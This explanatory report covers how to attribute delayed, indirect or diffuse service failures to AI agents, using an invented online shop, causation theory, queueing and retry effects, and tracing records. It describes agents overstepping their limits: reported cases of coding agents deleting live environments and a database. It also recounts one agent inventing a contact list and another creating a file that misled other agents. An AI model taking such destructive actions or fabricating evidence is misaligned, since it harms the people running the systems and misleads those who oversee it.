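# Attributing slow or indirect harms in connected systems to an AI agent

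## What would it mean for an AI agent to have caused a service failure?

Causal attribution means finding out which action made a difference to an outcome. Operators of websites, payment systems and other online services have long done this after a failure, mostly by asking what changed recently and who changed it. Increasingly, the change was made by an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts on other systems through software tools and has some freedom to choose its steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model running in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. A program around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action back until a person approves it.

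Agents write and change code, and they have begun to look after live systems. Stevens (2026) says in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that they now help smaller engineering teams find the causes of outages and patch faster. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating a control system and points out that agents are extremely complex software. A team may well use one agent to find out whether another agent caused its outage.

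Some cases need little investigation. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev noticed while the deletion was still under way. Tracing the cause is much harder when nothing goes wrong at first and the part that eventually fails is one the agent never touched.

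### The shop

In this invented example, an online shop runs on several services, which are separate programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. One service shows product pages with prices, and another, checkout, takes orders and payments. Both depend on the same database, so neither can work if it stops responding. To reduce the load on the database, the shop keeps a cache, a store of recently fetched prices. A product page uses a stored price for up to 60 minutes, after which the shop has to fetch it from the database again.

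Customers complain about stale prices, and on Monday at 10:00 an agent assigned to fix them cuts the cache's expiry time from 60 minutes to 5. The prices are now fresh. But the shop may have to fetch the same price twelve times an hour instead of once, and load on the database rises from 60% of its capacity to 80%. Nothing breaks. The rise is visible in the shop's telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces that a running system records about itself), but 80% doesn't trigger an alarm. On Friday at 18:00 a sale begins and traffic rises by 30%, which would push the database to 104% of its capacity. Requests pile up and checkout fails.

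If load grows in proportion to traffic, there are four possible Fridays:

| Cache expiry | No sale | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60% | 78% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 104% |

Grigorev's loss was direct harm because the agent damaged what it acted on. The shop's loss is indirect because the agent changed a cache, and the damage reached checkout through the database. Checkout is a downstream service, meaning that it depends, directly or through other services, on the one the agent changed. The harm is also delayed by four days and eight hours. Harm can be indirect or delayed without being both. On a busier Monday, the same change could have brought checkout down within minutes, and an agent can directly delete a file that nobody misses until the end of the month.

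Harm can also be diffuse, consisting of many small effects or resulting from many small actions, none decisive alone. Suppose forty agents had each changed one setting and added half a percentage point of load. The shop would go into Friday at the same 80%, and no single change would stand out in the graphs.

### Four questions in one

When people ask whether an AI caused an outage, they may be asking any of these:

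1. Did the agent take the action?
2. Did the action make a difference to the outcome?
3. Who authorised it?
4. Did the agent, or whoever instructed it, intend harm?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. For the shop, the transcript of the agent's run (its instructions, tool calls and their results) should establish whether the agent edited the cache. The table shows whether the edit made a difference. The question of authority also involves whoever gave the agent the task and whoever gave it permission to edit live settings without review.

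A public dispute over an outage at Amazon shows what happens when people confuse these. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region. The Financial Times reported the story, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". In a February 2026 statement, Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was to blame. The company wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

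These two accounts are compatible. The newspaper's sources were talking about who took the action, and Amazon was talking about who had made it possible. If the deletion happened as the sources described, the outage depended on both the deletion and the excess permissions that allowed it. Perhaps a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that possibility doesn't show that the agent had no part in this outage.

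The confusion recurred in March 2026, after a run of outages in Amazon's shopping business. Amazon stated that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". It said the company's systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Nolan reports that internal documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting the document was written for. It is hard to say whether Amazon's statement contradicted the early draft without knowing which of the four questions "unrelated to AI" was meant to answer.

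Lawyers have long kept such questions apart, and Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply the lawyers' scheme to groups of AI agents. Their auditing system reports separately on duty (which rules applied), breach (who broke them), causation and harm, so it can express verdicts that a single label like "culprit" can't. If a second agent had rewritten the shop's returns page on Wednesday without the required approval, it would have broken a rule without affecting what happened on Friday. The cache agent may have followed every rule, even if the failure would not have happened without its actions. When Du and Chen held the causal facts fixed and varied only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Two investigators can therefore agree on everything that happened in the shop and still disagree about fault because nobody wrote down what the agent was allowed to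 do.

The 2005 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and someone who causes harm without doing anything unlawful may not be liable. Under modern law, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible, so an AI agent cannot be held liable for a change it made.

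The load graph can't show whether the agent intended the failure. An agent that had read the sales calendar and worked out the 104% would have left the same telemetry as one that knew nothing of the sale. Knowledge matters when we blame people, too. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment is a cause of the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if they didn't know of the side effect and could not have been expected to know. With AI, it is also harder to say what "intend" means. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "pursue objectives" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, and say explicitly that these words do not imply human-like intent. Sabotage, meaning harm that an agent does on purpose while appearing to do its work, is best read in the same way, as a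 claim about what the agent's behaviour was directed at.

### The but-for test

The most common way to decide whether an action made a difference is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American civil and criminal law. The test compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest had run its course.

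If the expiry time had stayed at 60 minutes, Friday's load would have been 78% and checkout would have worked, so the agent's change passes the test. If the change had been kept but the sale called off, load would have stayed at 80% and checkout would also have worked, so the sale passes too. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, in which a forest is so wet that it takes both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match to set it alight. Both are causes of the fire. Similarly, "it was the sale" may be a true answer for the shop, but it doesn't rule out the agent's change as a cause.

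To apply the test, somebody has to decide what would have happened in place of the agent's action. Had the agent chosen 15 minutes, load might have been about 65% on Monday and 85% on Friday, and checkout would have stayed up. Had the agent done nothing, an engineer might have set the same 5 minutes by hand on Tuesday, and checkout would have failed anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. Without that act, the life preserver might have been on board, or heavy seas might have destroyed it. For operators, the natural comparison is usually the previous setting, here 60 minutes, since they would restore it if they undid the change.

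The comparison should also remove only the agent's edit and leave everything before Monday at 10:00 as it was, including the stale prices and the planned sale. This excludes the argument that, without the edit, there can't have been any complaints about prices, and that a shop with happier customers would not have needed a sale. The philosopher David Lewis called such reasoning backtracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis ruled it out because it produces dependence between events that have no causal connection.

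Causation also has to be proved. The 78% in the invented shop is assumed, but real operators have to estimate it, and their estimates can be as shaky as a guess about whether a shipmate would have thrown the life preserver in time. Often they can honestly give only a probability that the failure would not have happened without the change, known as the probability of necessity, rather than a yes or a no.

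Even with perfect information, the test counts too many things as causes. A database a tenth larger would have handled Friday's load, so the decision not to buy one counts as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. In another of its examples, a railway culpably delays a train, and a flood hits the train much later and much further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, but few people would say the delay caused it. An agent is in much the same position as that railway if its slow test run delays a software release from Thursday to Friday, when a cloud provider has an outage. The cache change is different because, from Monday onwards, it left the shop with less spare capacity in every busy hour, which made a failure more likely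 on any day.

### Where the test misleads

**Two sufficient causes.** Suppose the sale page has a new live stock counter, which starts running on Friday at 18:00 and adds exactly as much database load as the agent's shorter expiry time. Load would be 130% with both changes, 104% with either one alone, and 78% with neither. Checkout fails at 104% but works at 78%, so removing only one change would not prevent the failure, and by the but-for test neither change caused it. The legal textbook case is a house in the path of two fires, each large enough to burn it down. Courts have consistently refused to conclude that neither fire was a cause.

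There are two well-known ways to fix the test. Halpern allows it to be applied under a contingency. If we suppose the stock counter is absent, the agent's change makes a difference, since load is 104% with the change and 78% without it. The other fix comes from legal theory and is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The agent's change, the sale and the size of the database are together enough for a failure, but the sale and the size of the database are not enough without the change. Under either approach, the change and the counter both count as causes. How much responsibility each bears is a separate question.

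The same problem arises with the forty agents that each added half a point of load. Undoing any one of their changes would still leave Friday's load above 103%, and getting it below 100% would require undoing seven. So an investigator who tests the changes one at a time will clear all forty.

**A cause overtaken by another.** Now suppose there is no counter, but a faulty software release was due at 18:10 on Friday and would have crashed checkout on its own. The release never went out, because the shop's deployment tool stops all releases while checkout is failing. If the agent had left the cache alone, checkout would have been healthy at 18:10, the release would have gone out, and checkout would have failed anyway. The but-for test therefore doesn't count the agent's change as a cause, even though that change did the damage. Philosophers call this preemption. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and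 Knobe, 2009) illustrates it with an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands by, ready to do it if the assassin doesn't.

One remedy is to define the harm more strictly, as checkout failing *at 18:00*. Without the agent's change, checkout would not have failed then, so the change at least brought the failure forward. Courts sometimes reason this way, but the level of detail needs a limit. If the investigator describes the outage down to the last error message, every change of the past month becomes a cause of the outage exactly as it occurred. The more principled remedy is a modified version of Halpern's definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also adopts. This version lets the investigator hold some facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. Here, the faulty release did not go out. If the investigator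 holds that fact fixed and restores the 60 minutes, checkout stays up. The agent's change is therefore a cause, and the release is not.

The case would be different if traffic had risen by 70%, because load would then have reached 102% even with the old setting. The sale alone would have been enough to make checkout fail, and we could blame the agent's change only for making it fail earlier in the rush and more badly.

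**An omission.** Suppose the agent had instructions to check the database load a day after any change to the cache, and to undo the change if the load was above 75%, but it never checked. Checkout would have survived if it had, so its failure to check passes the but-for test. But so does everyone else's failure to check, including that of people whose jobs had nothing to do with the database. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses the philosophers' version of this problem, in which a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so her omission passes the test too.

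The gardener is different because watering was the gardener's job. Similarly, the law usually holds people liable for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a special position, had taken on the task, or had created the danger. By that reasoning, the agent's failure to look is a serious candidate for a cause, and the accounts department's is not. But investigators have to look for omissions deliberately, because an action that nobody took leaves no entry in a log. Du and Chen tested language models as judges on 74 simulated accidents in which the only breach was a failure to send a required stop command. The models blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the party that had failed to send the command. On 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, the models blamed someone in every run, although the prompt explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer.

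### Picking out one cause

Even in the plain version of the story, the agent's change, the sale, the size of the database and the absence of an alarm at 80% all pass the but-for test. Yet incident reports tend to have a box for *the* cause. John Stuart Mill thought that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call one condition the cause and deny that name to the others. Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it.

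More recent writers think the habit serves a purpose. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that what people call the cause tends to be a suitable place to intervene. They draw on an experiment about a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when an important message comes in. Both acts were needed to produce the problem, but participants agreed that the professor had caused it and disagreed that the assistant had. Woodward reviews a larger body of such experiments and finds that when an effect needs two factors together, people tend to pick the unusual or rule-breaking one as the cause. When either factor would have been enough, they tend to pick the more normal one.

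If engineers judge as the participants did, how unusual an event is will affect whether they see it as the cause. The shop holds sales all the time, but an agent rewriting a live cache setting may be new, so the agent's change will look like the cause partly because it is new. In a company where agents make a hundred such changes a day and sales come once a year, people would be inclined to see the sale as the cause, even though the loads in the table are the same in both companies.

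Woodward argues that which cause we should select depends on our goals, but that once the goal is clear, the answer can be objectively right or wrong. If the shop's engineers want to keep agents from doing this again, the relevant cause is that nothing checked the agent's change against demand in the busiest hour of the week. The team that plans capacity will care more about how little spare capacity the database had. Who made the change may hardly matter to a customer seeking compensation, because the shop bears the risk of its own systems.

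In the dispute over the December outage, Amazon named the misconfigured permissions as the cause, and the safeguards it added included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what to repair. It was also convenient for Amazon, which sells coding agents, and it left open whether Kiro should have deleted anything. Halpern remarks that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, meaning which factors to treat as things that could have been different and which to treat as background. Someone who treats the agent's behaviour as background, as they might with any other tool, will find only human errors.

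## Why does the damage appear later, or somewhere else?

For four days after the agent shortened the shop's cache expiry, the database was busier but nothing else seemed wrong. A busier database matters mostly when its queries have to wait a long time.

### Queues

Suppose the database runs one query at a time and each takes 10 milliseconds on average, so it can run 100 a second. Its utilisation is the share of time it is busy. Even at 60% utilisation, some queries wait because they arrive at random moments, sometimes several close together.

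Let S be the mean time a query takes to run, U the utilisation, N the mean number of queries in the database (waiting or running), and R the mean response time, from a query's arrival to its answer. A new query finds N others ahead of it on average. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and running times vary at random, each of those needs a further S on average, even the one already running. So R = S + N × S. Little's law adds that N equals the arrival rate multiplied by R. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is just the utilisation, N × S equals U × R. That gives R = S + U × R, and therefore

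R = S / (1 − U)

| Database load | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| 60% (before the change) | 25 ms |
| 78% (sale, old setting) | 45 ms |
| 80% (after the change) | 50 ms |
| 95% | 200 ms |
| 99% | 1,000 ms |

The agent's change doubled the database's response time on Monday, from 25 ms to 50 ms. A product page that needs one query and used to load in 500 ms now loads in 525 ms, and no customer will complain. Real databases run many queries at once, so as load grows, their response time rises slowly for longer than if they ran one query at a time, and then climbs more sharply.

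The bend also explains why diffuse harm is easy to miss. Half a percentage point of extra load adds about 0.3 ms when the database is at 60%, and about 22 ms when it is at 95%. In a quiet hour, any one of the forty agents' changes would have an effect almost too small to measure.

Above 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. On Friday 104 queries arrive each second and the database finishes 100, so the backlog grows by four a second. After 50 seconds, 200 queries are waiting and a new one waits two seconds. If the programs calling the database time out after two seconds, the first errors appear almost a minute after the sale begins.

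The damage may also appear away from its cause. Product pages sent the extra queries, but checkout's queries wait in the same line, so checkout's log shows slow database calls. If the database records only the time it spends running each query, and not the time the query waits, its log still shows a normal 10 ms. Neither log contains anything about the cache.

### Retries and cascades

Programs usually retry a failed call, which works well against random faults. If each attempt fails one time in ten, three retries reduce the failures to one in 10,000 and add only 11% to the load. If p is the chance that an attempt fails, each request takes 1 + p + p² + p³ attempts on average. During an overload p approaches 1 and the sum approaches 4, so the shop's 104 queries a second can grow to 416, while the database can run only 100.

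Retries multiply further when services call one another in a chain. If a product page calls a pricing service, which calls a stock service, which calls the database, and each of the three makes up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries.

A similar failure hit the code-hosting company GitHub on August 17, 2026, after a new peak in traffic overwhelmed one data centre. According to the newsletter Main Branch, a bug in the code editor VS Code made each failed request for a login token trigger many more, and traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub recovered at 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02. On a graph of raw requests, a surge of repeated requests like this, called a retry storm, looks like an influx of new customers or an attack. To recognise a retry storm, operators need each request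 to be marked as new or repeated.

Overload can also spread from one part of a system to another in a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads the next. If four sites share the traffic at 80% of their capacity and one drops out, the other three have to run at 107%. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes a case that began on August 6 with a routine deployment to Actions, its service for running automated jobs. Replacing the running programs briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic shifted to the others, which were already close to their limits. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. Engineers rolled the deployment back and confirmed that its contents were not at fault.

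GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) goes further and denies that a code or configuration change caused either outage, calling both capacity failures. Yet in the company's own report, the August 6 incident starts with a deployment. Both can be true if the deployment was only the trigger, meaning the last event before the failure. A trigger may matter less than the conditions it met. If an agent had started that deployment, the log would show the agent acting minutes before a ten-hour outage. The shop's log is misleading in the opposite way, because the agent's change came four days before checkout failed, while the sale appears right next to the failure.

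### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Suppose the rush in the shop ends at 18:30 and demand falls back to 80 queries a second, which the database can handle. Checkout may well stay down, because every request is still timing out. With three retries per request, the database receives up to 320 queries a second and spends much of its time answering queries that have already timed out. New requests then time out too and add their own retries.

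*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave engineers a common framework for such cases. In a metastable failure, a temporary overload sets off an effect that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about problems of this kind.

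*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a server can stay overloaded after a surge in requests ends. The server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients normally send 30. Clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a mild surge, but after a worse one the backlog grows without limit, even though clients have gone back to sending 30 new requests per step. Serving new requests before repeated ones can remove the problem without adding capacity.

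To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). They found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. About 45% of the triggers were either existing bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes. In 45% of the cases, there was more than one trigger. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. These counts are rough, because many reports lacked detail and the researchers had to judge whether each failure was metastable. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the sample can't show what share of all failures is metastable.

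An outage like this needs separate explanations for why it began and why it lasted. The agent's cache change helps explain why the shop failed at 18:00. If checkout is still down at 19:00, the retry rule is the reason, and somebody may have written that rule years ago. The shop was vulnerable to this kind of failure even with the old expiry time, since 60 queries a second with four attempts each would come to 240. Because retries are sustaining the outage, restoring the old expiry time partway through might not bring checkout back, and an engineer who tried it could wrongly conclude that the cache change played no part.

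Evidence of what sustained a failure can be short-lived. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter in which traffic peaked after 48 minutes and the share of successful requests began to drop. Operators cut the traffic at 83 minutes and again at 106. The success rate kept falling even though load was now more than 20% lower than before the peak. Clearing unused data from memory was slowing requests down, and the slow requests then filled more memory. The service recovered only when operators restarted it. Restarting was right for users, but a restart empties the queues and the memory, where an investigator would most want to look.

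Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that overload is only a symptom of the underlying fault, a loop in which each part's adjustments to stabilise itself destabilise the others. They describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which such a loop made the number of active servers swing up and down.

On either account, an investigator who inspects one part at a time will find each one working as its designers intended.

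### Failures that health checks miss

Monitoring often checks something simpler than what customers need. Suppose the shop's monitor checks once a minute that checkout is running, using a request that needs no database query. If checkout's database queries fail, the dashboard stays green even though nobody can pay. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as one where at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitoring reports it as healthy.

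Their examples come from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In one, virtual machines had severe network problems, caused for instance by a driver bug, but the regular signals showing that they were running still reached the monitor by a local route that didn't use the faulty network. Nobody began repairs until a customer complained. In another, a storage or network fault cut a virtual machine off from its disk and crashed it, but the monitoring system recorded the failure as a fault in the computing cluster. Teams responsible for different subsystems then blamed each other because none of them had clear evidence of the cause.

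Redundancy can spread the symptoms further. Suppose a network has four core switches, one of which silently drops some data, and a customer request needs answers from 20 servers. If each exchange goes through a randomly chosen switch, the chance that the request uses the faulty one is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%. Nearly every request is at risk of delay, and the slow requests don't show which switch is faulty.

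Gray failures also delay detection. They often start as a minor fault that the system masks, grow until users notice, and set off an alarm only when the service goes down. For example, an agent might introduce a memory leak on Monday that users notice as slowness on Wednesday and that triggers the alarm on Friday. A search for changes made just before the alarm would miss the agent's change.

### Dormant faults

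Some faults do no damage until a particular condition arises. GitHub's status text, as reposted in Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History*, describes a failure that began when a certificate, a file that proves a service's identity, expired. Engineers had already stored a replacement, but they had paused the step that puts new certificates into use because it had set off earlier incidents. The pause was a sensible precaution and did no harm until the old certificate expired, so a list of that day's changes could not have explained the failure.

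The condition may also lie in a different system. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of Cisco gives an example from Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic. A permissions change made a database query return duplicate results, which produced a valid but oversized configuration file. Another program rejected the file because it exceeded a size limit that had been harmless until then. Someone starting from the rejected file would have to work back through two systems to reach the permissions change.

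Occasionally the problem is in the records themselves. According to Plushcap's *GitHub Availability Report*, a summary of GitHub's own report, a misconfiguration disrupted the display of agents' session activity from November 26 to December 8, 2025. Anyone checking on an agent during that time might have had trouble seeing what it had done.

### Corrupted data

Wrong data can remain after the fault that produced it is gone, because other programs copy it and calculate with it. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced a case of data loss at Facebook to one core of one processor. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. A program used this calculation to find file sizes and skipped any file of size zero. The files went missing from a database, an application that needed them failed,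 and the querying system reported critical data loss. The faulty machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers found the machine only after turning on extra logging at every step across all the machines involved.

Google's engineers found a case where causal attribution is even harder. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, warns that small code changes can cause large shifts in reliability on defective processors. DSHR (2021), in *Unreliability At Scale*, quotes the paper's account of a data-analysis system that began to give wrong answers after a change to a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more heavily, and on a few machines those instructions didn't work. If an agent had written that change, the change would pass the but-for test as a cause of the wrong answers, but a reviewer might still find no mistake in the code. Another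 defective core encrypted data wrongly and reversed its own error when decrypting, so the data came out as gibberish only when a different core decrypted it.

The more processors a company runs, the more seriously an investigator should take faulty hardware as an alternative to blaming the agent. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in every thousand processors at Google corrupts data silently, and Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a company with 5,000 processors should expect around five bad ones. A company with 20 has only about a 2% chance of having even one, so a bad edit is usually the better guess. Hardware faults are also hard to prove. Manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the suspect chips that Google sent back for analysis.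 Meta notes that in AI training, the effects can take weeks or months to show.

Software can corrupt data just as quietly. GitHub (2026) reports that on April 23 a fault in its merge queue, which combines approved code changes in order, made some merges undo earlier ones. The fault affected 2,092 sets of changes in 658 repositories. The earlier work was still stored, but the current version of the code was wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. Because the reversal was part of a later merge, the history could make it look as if the person or agent who submitted that later change had deleted a colleague's work.

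### Many agents, one service

Enough agents using the same service can overload it even if none of them makes a faulty change. The best-documented case is GitHub, which said in its April update that the main driver of its load was the rapid growth of agent-based software development since late December 2025. It had begun planning for ten times its capacity in October, and by February it was designing for thirty times. Monthly commits, which are saved sets of code changes, then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August. On August 26, a burst of events pushed a shared database past its limit during a daily peak, and automated jobs failed to start or queued for far longer than usual. GitHub said its shared infrastructure had not kept up with growth.

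The link from growth to outages is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that agents are driving the growth. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that weekly public commits on GitHub rose from 27.7 million in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Over the same period, those labelled as the work of the coding agent Claude Code rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million. This rise accounts for only about 8% of the total increase, and all labelled AI tools together made roughly 5% of the commits. AI World (2026) found that, in a set of critical open-source projects, the share of proposed changes with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

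GitHub could still be right despite these figures, because many agents leave no label and commits are a poor measure of load. An agent may search, read files and run tests many times before it saves anything. But to apply the but-for test to agents as a group, GitHub would need to estimate its traffic without them, and the labels identify too few agents for that. Applying the test to one agent at a time would find none of them to be a cause, as with the shop's forty.

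Agents can also react to one another. Vaccaro imagines three of them responding to a slow database. One adds capacity, another sees the spare capacity and starts to consolidate it, and a third sends more traffic through the same database, which is down two minutes later. Every action looks reasonable in the logs. The story is invented, and Vaccaro runs a Cisco business that would benefit if companies worried about such failures, but each step is an ordinary operation. Hochstein expects a related problem, where agents try to repair a failure they don't understand and make it worse before any person gets involved. Engineers would then have to separate the original fault from the several changes the agents had made while trying to repair it.

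## What records are needed to connect an agent's action to a later failure?

Suppose an agent working for Marta, who manages the shop's product pages, changed a cache setting on Monday that caused payments to fail on Friday. An investigator who starts from the failed payments has to trace them back to that change. Five links connect Marta's request to the failed payments, each with its own record.

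| Link | Record | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Transcript | Marta's request to fix the stale prices, and whatever else the agent read |
| Identity | Access log | This particular run of the agent, acting for Marta |
| Tool call | Transcript and the tool's own log | A call on Monday at 10:00 to set the expiry time to 5, and the tool's reply |
| Change | Configuration history | Expiry time changed from 60 minutes to 5, saved as version 418 |
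| Affected requests | Traces and database measurements | More queries from product pages after the change, and checkout's queries waiting on Friday |

The tool call and the resulting change need separate records because a tool may do something other than what the call was meant to do. If the agent sends "5" for five minutes and the tool treats it as five seconds, the transcript looks fine and only the configuration history shows the mistake.

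Most companies probably keep some version of these records already, but in different systems. Engineers can easily match them only if the records share identifiers. If the transcript includes the version number 418, an engineer looking at the setting can search for that number to find the agent's run. If the two records share only a timestamp, the engineer has to guess which of the changes saved around 10:00 was the agent's.

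### How a trace follows a request

A trace is the linked record of one request as it passes through several services. When a customer opens a product page, the first service generates a random trace identifier, say 7f3a. It also records its own part of the work, called a span, with a start time, an end time and a span identifier, say 01. When it calls the price service, it sends both identifiers in a header, a line of extra information attached to the call. The price service records its own span as 02, with the same trace identifier and 01 as the parent. If it then queries the database, it passes on 7f3a and 02. Software can later collect every span labelled 7f3a and use the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of calls.

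A trace can include an agent's tool call. Monday's trace could run from Marta's instruction through the agent to the service that stores settings. But it ends when that service saves the new expiry time, and customers' payments on Friday start new traces, so no trace contains both the agent's action and a failed payment.

The shop can make part of the connection by having the price service record the current configuration version in each of its spans. Friday's product-page traces then include "418", which engineers can match to the agent's run. The failed checkouts are harder to connect because their traces show only a slow database. No single trace can show how the load on the database changed, so the database also has to count queries by the service that sent them. Engineers can then explain the slowness by comparing how many queries the product pages sent before and after version 418.

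Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps 1%, plenty of Friday's traces survive, but there is a 99% chance that the single trace of the agent's change on Monday is gone. Agents change live settings much less often than customers open pages, so the shop could afford to keep every trace of such a change.

### Where the chain breaks

A queue breaks the trace if the program that adds a message doesn't attach the trace identifier. Even when it does, if a worker processes 100 messages together, the batch has 100 parents. A tree of calls allows only one, so the tracing software has to store links to all 100 traces instead. A scheduled job that starts at 03:00 has no incoming request to take an identifier from. If an agent set up the job last week, the job's definition has to include the identifier of the agent's run, or the connection is lost.

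Stored data can carry an agent's influence even further. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, and every agent that later found it treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Agents could pick up the false belief from the file without any further messages, so a message log alone would not explain what happened. A note on the file recording who created it, and on what evidence, would have helped.

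An agent's memory can have the same effect. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a stored item can sit unused and then influence the agent again when a later task retrieves it. Suppose the cache agent saved a note on Monday that shorter expiry times fix stale data, and a month later another run applied this advice to the stock cache. The later transcript would show the note, but an engineer would need Monday's transcript to find out where it came from.

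Actions are also harder to trace when they pass through another company's systems. A supplier's systems may drop the shop's trace identifier, and the shop has no right to search the supplier's logs. Reid and colleagues propose that companies whose agents interact each keep and sign records of their own agents' actions, and agree on a shared system of identities so that they can join the records after an incident. The companies would need to make this agreement before anything goes wrong.

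### What the standard for agent traces covers

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing telemetry, with shared names for common operations. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, shows the resulting names in its documentation. The shop's trace might contain a span called "invoke_agent price-helper", and under it one called "execute_tool set_cache_expiry".

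Later releases cover more of the path. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says these conventions cover the agent's side, the tool's side, and how trace information passes between them. If both sides follow the conventions, an engineer can trace a call into the tool.

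OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in "Development" status, so names can change. Version 1.37 replaced the label "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch versions by default. A company with older and newer agents may therefore record the same fact under two names, and a search for one name will miss agents that use the other. A span for a tool call also doesn't show what the setting was before or which later requests used the new one, so the shop has to record those itself.

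### Agents behind a shared login

Suppose the access log shows that "marta" changed the expiry time. Marta may have typed the change, or her agent may have used her password. If all forty agents in the shop share a login called "deploy", the log won't even show which team the change came from.

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* uses a bank transfer to illustrate the problem. If the log lists Alice as the approver, but her password was stored in an agent's settings, the log doesn't prove that she approved the transfer. Agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account raise the same doubt, as do bearer tokens, which are strings of characters that give access to whoever holds them.

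The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and credentials, and to record whom it is acting for. Reid and colleagues add that identifiers should distinguish individual running copies of an agent. Otherwise the shop might learn that "the price agent" made the change without knowing which of ten simultaneous runs to examine. They also warn about agents that serve several people. If the shop's agent takes requests from Marta and the stock team, the log also has to name who requested each task.

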